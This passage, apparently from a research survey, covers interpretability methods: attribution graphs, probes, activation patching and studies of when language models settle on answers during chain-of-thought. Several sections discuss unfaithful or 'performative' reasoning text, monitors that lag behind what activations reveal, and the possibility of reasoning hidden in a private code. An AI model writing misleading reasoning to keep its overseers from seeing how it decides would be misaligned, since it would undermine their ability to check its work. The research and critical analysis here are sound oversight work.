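Researchers need some idea of which parts of a model to patch, and attribution graphs can suggest them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these graphs. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute, called a transcoder, for the layers that transform information at each token position. The transcoder is made of features like those in the addition example, and only a few of its features are active at once. The network with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.

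The substitute's outputs differ somewhat from the original ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire distinguishes a full replacement model, which leaves these differences in, from a local one, which corrects for them by adding them back for the prompt under study. Attribution graphs use the local version, whose output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. The graph contains "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

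The edges of the graph show how much each feature contributes to others. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*,

edge = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a Texas feature, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

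In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by altering the same features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led Claude to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

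They then replaced the middle step, using features for California identified from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the best evidence here because the two-step explanation predicted the specific wrong answer it produced. An association between California and Sacramento could produce the same answer, but the suppression tests suggest that the request for a capital also mattered. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step lookup and a shortcut to reach its original answer.

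Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing both features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the predicted final word. Making the same change at other positions, as a control, had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

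### Readable information beside a wrong explanation

If a model's activations contain the right information while it writes an explanation, one might expect the explanation to be right as well. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tested this by training models to make such information easy to read. Each training example contains a problem, an explanation in ordinary language, and a claim that a verifier can check. The training loss, which measures how badly the model is doing, is

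*L* = *L*_LM + λ_claim *L*_claim + λ_cons *L*_cons.

*L*_LM penalises wrong predictions of the next token, and *L*_claim penalises wrong claims. The added term, *L*_cons, penalises the errors of a linear classifier that predicts the verifier's result from the average of the activations over a chosen part of the text, usually the explanation. Each λ sets the weight of its term. Unlike training an ordinary probe, training with this loss changes the network itself so that the classifier can predict the result.

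They used five settings, each with its own measure:

| Setting | What the verifier supplies | Measure | With added loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One of eight labels | Claim follows patched activations | 73–89% | 31% |
| LeanCheck | Whether Lean accepts a short proof | Classifier follows a swapped explanation | 100% | about 50% |
| KataGo | A Go program's estimate of the chance of winning, in ten bands | Classifier picks the right band | 81.1% | 25.1% |
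| Code | Twelve properties of a program, such as its running time | Classifier's average accuracy | 98.6% | 28.6% |
| FEVER | Whether some evidence supports a statement | Classifier follows swapped evidence | 39% | 34% |

The FEVER row shows results for a small transformer trained from scratch. A pretrained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, followed the swapped evidence 46% of the time. When the classifier could also see the statement, its accuracy in the small transformer rose from 44% to 99%, probably because the statement's wording often revealed the label. This high accuracy was a poor sign that the model had used the evidence.

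LeanCheck has the clearest controls. The classifier reached 100% accuracy when it read the explanation, but only 52% with the wrong span and 41% with random labels. The swap test paired correct proofs with explanations of why a proof fails, and broken proofs with explanations of why one works. Classifiers were trained on either the explanation or the proof, and each always followed the one it was trained on. In the version whose explanations allowed perfect classification, the model's own written verdict was right only 64% of the time, so the model often failed to use information that was available.

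The gap between activations and text is widest in the code setting. In a manual review of 20 explanations, none correctly described what the program did. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-2, and the classifier reached 100%. Given a program for selection sort, which orders a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item, the model correctly labelled its running time as O(*n*²), meaning it grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Across the examples reviewed, the explanations gave the right running time only about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

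This result is less surprising given that the researchers deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so it learned to write irrelevant ones. Attention could still carry information about the program to the positions where the explanation stood, whatever words were there. The experiment is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but it can't show how often a probe succeeds when the explanation is wrong in models with ordinary training. Raising the weight of the added loss from 1 to 10,000 didn't improve the text either, because the classifier was already perfect after one pass through the training data and the added loss had nothing left to correct.

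Ananthula and Kumarappan call the explanations unfaithful because the algorithm described in them differs from the one in the model's claims. The mismatch makes the explanations wrong, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the claims. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the causal test for future work.

They also ran a causal test on activations in the synthetic setting. They saved the activations over one example's explanation, inserted them while the model processed an example with a different label, and checked which label the model claimed. Patching after the first of the model's two layers switched the claim to the first example's label in 73–89% of cases, depending on which part of the text the classifier had read during training, compared with 31% in the model without the added loss. Patching after the second layer never switched the claim, because no later layer could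 carry the new information to the position where the model writes its claim.

Patching the activations over the explanation switched the claim to the matching label in 31% of cases, which should not have happened if those activations contained nothing about the label. Yet in a comparable model without the added loss, the classifier was right only 8.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that information is absent.

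Because these models are small, the results are limited evidence about larger ones. The patching experiment used 64 pairs of examples and a two-layer network, which has few alternative routes to an answer. A large model may hold the same information in many places, so that one patch has little effect. The researchers argue that a lack of capacity did not cause the wrong explanations, because pretrained and untrained versions of GPT-2 did equally badly. But both versions had the same 124 million parameters, so the comparison tests the benefit of pretraining, not size.

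### Predicting faulty steps from the graph

An attribution graph could also help find mistakes in a chain of thought. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They replaced the relevant layers with transcoders and built a graph for each step the model wrote. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

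The model worked on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from GSM8K. A program labelled the steps as correct or faulty for the first two tasks, and a larger Llama model labelled them for GSM8K. The researchers checked a substantial part of the Llama model's labels by hand. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one (50% for guessing).

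| Tested on | Best simpler method | Trained on true-or-false | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

On each task, the classifier trained on that task beat all the simpler methods, including probes on the activations, which scored between 53% and 56%. Classifiers did poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. Only the one trained on arithmetic and tested on true-or-false expressions beat the best simpler method, and two of the others did worse than guessing. This counts against the idea that faulty reasoning has one recognisable form inside the network. Training on all three tasks worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K, but that classifier was trained on examples of each kind of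 error, so its results don't show whether it could detect new kinds.

The classifier is also less useful in practice than its scores suggest. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 79% of those in true-or-false expressions. Only 0.2% of the true-or-false steps were faulty, so out of 10,000 such steps it would catch 19 of the 20 mistakes and raise about 7,900 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a scientific instrument.

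The shape of the graph contributes less to the predictions than the paper's title suggests. In arithmetic, leaving out the measures of connections and paths lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 88.3%. The summary also includes the model's confidence in its next token, and measuring that doesn't require a graph.

Besides predicting errors, the researchers corrected two by changing the strength of individual features in the model. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but multiplied 7 by 14 next and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a very active feature associated with multiplying. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from that point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other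 error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

These repairs show that the features affected what the model wrote. They are weaker evidence of what caused the mistake, because the multiplication feature was in the last layer, right before the output. Suppressing it might stop the model from multiplying without revealing why it had ignored the brackets. Suppressing other equally active features in that layer would be a useful control.

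### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models seem to add by combining many partial rules, rather than by following the single procedure taught in schools. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues also examined how features connect across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to one of the numbers or its last digit. Others work like entries in a table, such as the entry for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and feed into features that represent some property of the sum. Almost no features represent the full answer until the very last layers.

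There is a mathematical reason for the table entries. Before its activation threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, which we can write as *f*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *v*(*y*). It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network therefore can't recognise a sum in one such step and needs something in between.

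Interventions support the separate rules, but not perfectly. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6 in 36 + 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had found similar rules in individual neurons and called them a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and identified a "Clock" algorithm, which works with remainders, like adding hours on a clock face. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found include rough and precise versions of the Clock algorithm, but some features, such as one for results that start with 95, don't fit it.

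Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Some networks learned the Clock algorithm, and others learned a less intuitive one that the researchers named Pizza. Small changes in the design or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel. Knowing how one model adds is therefore not enough to know how another does, even if both always give the right answer.

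### Several explanations for one network

A more basic objection is that researchers may find several explanations for the same network and have no way to choose between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

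Researchers searched a neural network that computes XOR for circuits, which are parts of a network that can produce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons whose states responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' steps would. They found such neurons for both algorithms, and there were 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network.

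The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation when it is found in different neurons, so many of the 45,543 explanations may describe the same procedure. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there are few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently but argue that someone would have to show why.

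Makou and colleagues studied the problem in real language models, five versions of the open model Pythia with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should produce D. The researchers extracted circuits with words of different frequencies, from rare to very common, using a method that removes a connection *e* if

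KL(*p*_full ‖ *p*_without *e*) < τ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit without *e*, and τ is a threshold. In the largest model, about 2.6% of the 80,581 connections remained.

The 75 resulting circuits differed from one another, and rarer words gave larger ones, but further tests suggested that the models copy rare and common words by the same mechanism. Connections found only in one frequency's circuit also improved performance on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections common to most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words made no reliable difference. Even repeated extractions with words of the same frequency produced different circuits. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used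 different components, and their tests detected the difference.

A common way of testing circuits would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those removed by the method that found the circuit. Doing so raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on the claim. The claim that the network used a middle step for Texas in the Dallas answer can be safe even though nobody knows the exact wiring, but only if every circuit that explains the answer equally well contains that step. Méloux and colleagues note that one could also drop the uniqueness requirement and ask only that an explanation predict and control behaviour. Such an explanation is enough to repair an error, but it may not be enough to identify which procedure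 the network followed.

### What the graphs leave out

Replacement models introduce errors. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Adding the error back ensures that the replacement gives the same output as the original model on the original prompt, but the two may still respond differently when researchers alter them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of identical changes in a smaller model and its local replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer after the change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

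On some prompts, the errors hide nearly all of the computation. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused. The graphs also don't explain how the model's attention patterns form. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude answered "B" because of a feature active next to that option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

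A replacement can also skip steps. Anthropic's transcoders let a feature in an early layer contribute directly to many later layers, which makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. Anthropic's version didn't show this. Such shortening is a risk when testing whether a model goes through an intermediate step, because some of the direct connection from Dallas to Austin, for example, could be a longer route that the replacement has compressed.

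Even an accurate graph may apply to few other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. Makou and colleagues cite a study in which a well-known circuit for choosing the right name at the end of sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from their successes and present them as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts. To claim that Claude generally finds capitals by first identifying the state, researchers would have to choose many cities beforehand, repeat the swap for each, and report how often it failed.

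### Work on larger models

The open models that outside researchers study with these methods are mostly fairly small. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method, and that these versions support models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which have about two and four billion parameters.

Simpler measurements can go somewhat further. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied five reasoning models, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters. They measured how much the activations change from one token to the next. For a response of *T* tokens, the score is

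score = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ Σₗ *W*[*t*, *l*] × ‖*h*[*t*, *l*] − *h*[*t* − 1, *l*]‖,

where *h*[*t*, *l*] is the list of activations at token *t* and layer *l*, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two such lists. The weight *W* is larger for layers that transform the activations most at that token.

Correct solutions tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones, particularly in mathematics and science. The difference was much smaller in subjects such as history and law, and in two models without reasoning training. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and in some cases the token count predicted correctness about as well as the score did. But for one model on a set of maths problems, the score still helped predict correctness among responses of similar length.

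The score also changed when experiments raised or lowered how much reasoning a task demanded, so it may indicate that a model is doing more internal work. It is also evidence that something differs inside the network when an answer is right. Unlike the Dallas experiment, however, it doesn't identify an intermediate result or show that the model used one.

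## Finding when the model settles on its answer

A model may write several paragraphs before it states an answer. If the answer was already fixed in the first paragraph, the later ones can't have produced it. They might check the answer, report how the model reached it, or only look like deliberation. Researchers therefore try to find where in the stated reasoning the answer becomes fixed.

### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

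Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stop a model's text at many points and look for the answer in three ways:

1. A probe predicts the model's final answer from the activations up to that point.
2. The researchers cut the text off and make the model answer at once.
3. A second model, called a monitor, reads the text so far and reports which answer it indicates, if any.

They then plot each method's accuracy against position in the text. If the probe and the forced answers are accurate from the start but the monitor is not, the model could have given its answer long before its text indicated one. If all three curves rise together, the text indicates the answer about as soon as the model could give it.

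For example, take the earlier problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday. The options are 102, 146, 190 and 204. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Point | Latest step in the text | Probe's probability for 190 | Forced answer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.40 | 190 (probability 0.45) | No answer |
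| 1 | 44 + 58 = 102 | 0.35 | 102 (0.60) | No answer |
| 2 | 2 × 44 = 88 | 0.84 | 190 (0.85) | No answer |
| 3 | 102 + 88 = 190 | 0.97 | 190 (0.98) | 190 |
| 4 | Check: 190 − 88 = 102 | 0.98 | 190 (0.99) | 190 |

Let *aₖ* be the forced answer at point *k*, *pₖ* its probability, and *aₙ* the answer at the end. One can define the commitment point as

*k*\* = the smallest *k* such that *aⱼ* = *aₙ* and *pⱼ* ≥ τ for every *j* from *k* to *n*.

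With a threshold τ of 0.8, the commitment point here is point 2, one step before the monitor finds the answer. The definition requires the answer to stay the same because an early match may not last. At point 0 the forced answer is already 190, but it changes to 102 after the first step. In a real example from *Drop the Act* (2026), the forced answer to a question about Post-it notes was 80 at the start, a number the model had copied from the question, and became the correct 163 only at step 6.

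The commitment point also doesn't show that the network had computed 190 by point 2. The text contained 102 and 88 by then, so the model could have added them when the researchers asked for the answer. A forced answer shows only that the model could do the remaining work without writing it down.

For yes-or-no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the model's own probabilities at each token:

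δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They place the commitment point where δ first favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and never favours the other answer afterwards. They tested a small Qwen3 model on questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to give its answer at the end of a five-line response. On average, its preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. In eight cases it became stable on a wrong answer, so the measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not it is correct.

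Zhang and colleagues also warn that restarting a model from different points in its own text can't show early commitment if the model always picks its most probable token. The model will reproduce the rest of the text from any point, so it will give the same answer every time regardless of when it settled on it.

### Early answers on easier questions

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

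The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose, so 0 means they rose at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its text kept pace with its answers much less well than R1's did on the hard GPQA questions.

Some researchers call reasoning text performative if the model keeps writing as though it were working out the answer, without revealing that it is already confident in one. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" once meant, a probe assigned over 90% probability to one of the four options before the reasoning text began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

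The word "performative" suggests a show for an audience, which the experiment doesn't establish. Boppana and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that developers mainly reward correct answers, so training puts little pressure on a model to be brief or to state its confidence early. The monitor could also report that the text didn't yet indicate an answer, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. It will therefore lag behind the probe whenever a model lists the options before choosing one, even if everything the model writes is accurate.

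Smaller models show a similar difference between tasks. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five models' activations from just before they began writing their reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 98.8%) when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge social behaviour. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most, the AUROC was between 69% and 88%.

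In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forced answer to forecasting questions matched its most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. Reasoning mainly increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

### Turning points and early stopping

Boppana and colleagues looked for reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in R1's answers to MMLU questions. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in those chains and 4.5% in the others. The difference suggests that the model does not write all of them performatively, without any change in its likely answer.

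This is some evidence that turning points reflect real uncertainty. But a rate about twice as high is much weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The timing was also inconsistent. R1's reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before shifts. The results changed substantially when the researchers altered how large a shift had to be or how many steps they searched.

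In one chain, the text and the probe's prediction did change together. R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code prints. It first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Boppana and colleagues also tested stopping a model's writing once the probe was confident enough. In their summary, this saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. For R1, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA, and both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

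Early stopping is good evidence that much of the text was unnecessary for getting the answer, at least on average. It is weaker evidence about any single chain. For example, a 90% threshold would have stopped the Python chain just before the model corrected itself.

### Before and after the commitment point

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence. If *pᵢ* is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence *i*, they compute

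Δᵢ = *pᵢ* − *pᵢ*₋₁

and place the boundary at the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on two sets of maths problems, logic puzzles and GPQA. For gpt-oss-20b on one of the maths sets, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence often took the model most of the way to its final answer.

The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma usually reached it 13–23% of the way through the text, and gpt-oss-20b 43–68%. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes gave confident answers that it later abandoned, and many of these recurred when it retried the same problem. This suggests that the earlier text helped the model find the answer.

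Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the full text and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged after edits before the boundary | Answer unchanged after edits after the boundary |
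|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers matter more, but the design of the comparison makes this result more likely. When the researchers edited the later text, the model could still see an intact derivation, whereas the text with early errors had nothing after it that might correct them. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so a model can settle on an answer, continue writing, and then change that answer if the new text contains errors.

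The study also excluded chains for which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers, and meant that every remaining chain contained a substantial rise in confidence somewhere.

Probes trained to detect the boundary could shorten the reasoning by up to 55%, with some loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

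### What 61.9% agreement measures

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when nine models reached an answer internally with when they wrote it, on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which token they make most likely. A step counted as internally committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. The text counted as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared in it.

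The two labels matched on 61.9% of steps on average. For example, if the network passes the threshold at step 3 of a ten-step chain and the text gives the answer at step 8, the labels differ for steps 3 to 7, so agreement is 50%. In 58% of the mismatches Li and colleagues detected, the internal probability had already stabilised but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this pattern left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more.

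Both labels refer to the correct answer, so a model gets 100% agreement if that answer never appears in its activations or its text. The 61.9% therefore doesn't measure how much of the reasoning is honest or useful. The scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain by differences in reasoning. On one benchmark, agreement was 90% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 19% for the 14-billion model and 90% for the 32-billion model. Some of that variation may come from how the measure handles each model's way of writing answers.

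Li and colleagues found lower agreement where written reasoning improved accuracy more (*r* = −0.42). This seems to contradict the finding that text and answer stay closer together on harder questions, but the correlation depended heavily on one planning benchmark and was not statistically significant when they used ranks instead of raw values.

### Arithmetic computed while the model writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a more favourable conclusion about written reasoning. They gave models short problems, such as finding *A* given *A* = 1 + *B* and *B* = 2 + 3. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out each step, including *B* = 5 and then *A* = 1 + 5. They trained separate probes to read each variable at every token position and layer.

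Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe could identify *B* in 50.5% of problems and *A* in only 17.9%. While it was writing, probes could identify both in every problem. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

Activation patching supported this result. Replacing the activations over the written steps with those from another problem could make the model give that problem's answer, but replacing the activations over the question had little effect. The answer depended most on the latest steps. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the intermediate results as they write and that the text faithfully reflects this computation. They didn't study whether the network's state before it starts writing determines which steps it writes.

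The same team had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). In that version, the probes identified *B* before the written reasoning in 99.7% of problems, and the team inferred that the model solved one-step calculations while reading the question. For the later version, they made sure that the test problems shared no sums with the probes' training problems.

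That change probably explains most of the fall from 99.7% to 50.5%. Few different sums have single-digit numbers and answers, so 10,000 training problems can include nearly all of them. The probe could then be doing the addition itself, as in the earlier carry example. Forced answers avoid this problem because they need no trained probe, but they let the model do more computation.

The earlier version also reports a patching experiment in which the researchers replaced activations in the question that seemed to hold the value of *B*. When the model wrote its own steps, its final answer always changed to match the new activations. When the researchers supplied the original steps, which contradicted those activations, the answer always matched the supplied steps. In this experiment, information from the question affected the answer only through the written steps.

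### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A model may recall the answer to an MMLU question at once, but it has to compute the value of *A* in a newly generated problem. Kudo and colleagues make this point about the probes of Cox and colleagues, which did well on tasks that need only general knowledge and worse on logical deduction. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, probes could decode the answer early in the text of the full DeepSeek-R1, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter version their accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

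The measures differ as well. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) compared forced answers with free continuations, in which the model finishes its reasoning from a given point. Both started from the first 10% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on maths problems. For 70% of the problems, at least three-quarters of the continuations were correct, but only 34% of the forced answers were. When the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations gave the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

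Wang and Zhu interpret the gap as evidence that the model knows an answer before it can state it. A simpler explanation is that the model does the rest of the work in the continuations. A model that solves a problem every time will pass their test at the beginning, even if it needs every step to reach the answer. Passing the test also doesn't mean the model has settled on its answer, since the average share of correct continuations fell from 81% halfway through the text to 68% near the end.

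Forcing a model to answer early can also make it appear to settle on its answer late. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model at three training stages on adding four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the sum before writing anything. Their forced answers became much less accurate once they began writing out their reasoning, then improved again near the end. Dalton counted an answer as settled only if it was correct and stayed correct at every later point. By that definition, at most 19% of reasoning chains in any comparison had settled by the halfway point.

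The drop means that one measure can show a chain as settled from the start while another shows it as unsettled until the end. It doesn't mean that the network lost the answer, because asking for the total in the middle of a column addition may bring out a partial result instead.

### Testing whether an early answer is fixed

To decide between these accounts, researchers would need to test the same model on easy and hard questions and find points where its answer can be read from its activations but isn't yet in the text. They could then change the next written steps so that they lead to a different answer. In separate runs, they could leave the text alone and patch the activations that seem to carry the answer. If the answer is already fixed, it should stay the same when the text is changed but not when the activations are patched. If the model is still working out the answer in writing,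 the answer should change to match the edited steps. Each change would need a matched control.

Some results suggest that a model can still change an early answer. In Cox and colleagues' study, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers on the anachronism task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of them in every model, although probes could predict the original answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Dalton gave two versions of the Olmo model complete but wrong solutions to ten problems that both could solve without written reasoning. One version then gave the wrong answer to all ten, and the other to seven.

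Cox and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by pushing its activations in the direction their probe had found. This changed answers more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they applied the push throughout the written reasoning, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer while the model writes, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand.

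An early answer may be a guess that the later text happens to confirm, and sometimes the later text fails to correct a wrong guess. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors a model made on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it until the end.

Text that leaves the answer unchanged may still be a useful check. Suppose a model's answer at the midpoint is right in 95 of 100 chains, and the later text corrects three of the five errors. The later text leaves the answer unchanged in 97 chains, but it reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%. To measure this benefit, researchers have to look separately at the chains where the midpoint answer was wrong.

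## Measuring what a model can work out without writing

Stated reasoning is stronger evidence of how a model reached an answer if the model can't reach it without writing. Suppose a model gets 95% of a set of problems right when it writes out its reasoning, but only 2% when it has to answer immediately (its no-chain-of-thought, or no-CoT, performance). Then at least 93% of the problems are ones it got right only when it wrote out its reasoning. If the scores on an easier set are 95% and 90%, that may be true of as few as 5% of the problems, and on the others the written reasoning could be justifying answers the model already had.

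Even a large gap between a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning doesn't show that the text means what it seems to mean, because a model that wrote its intermediate results in a private code would also fail without them.

### Why writing adds serial compute

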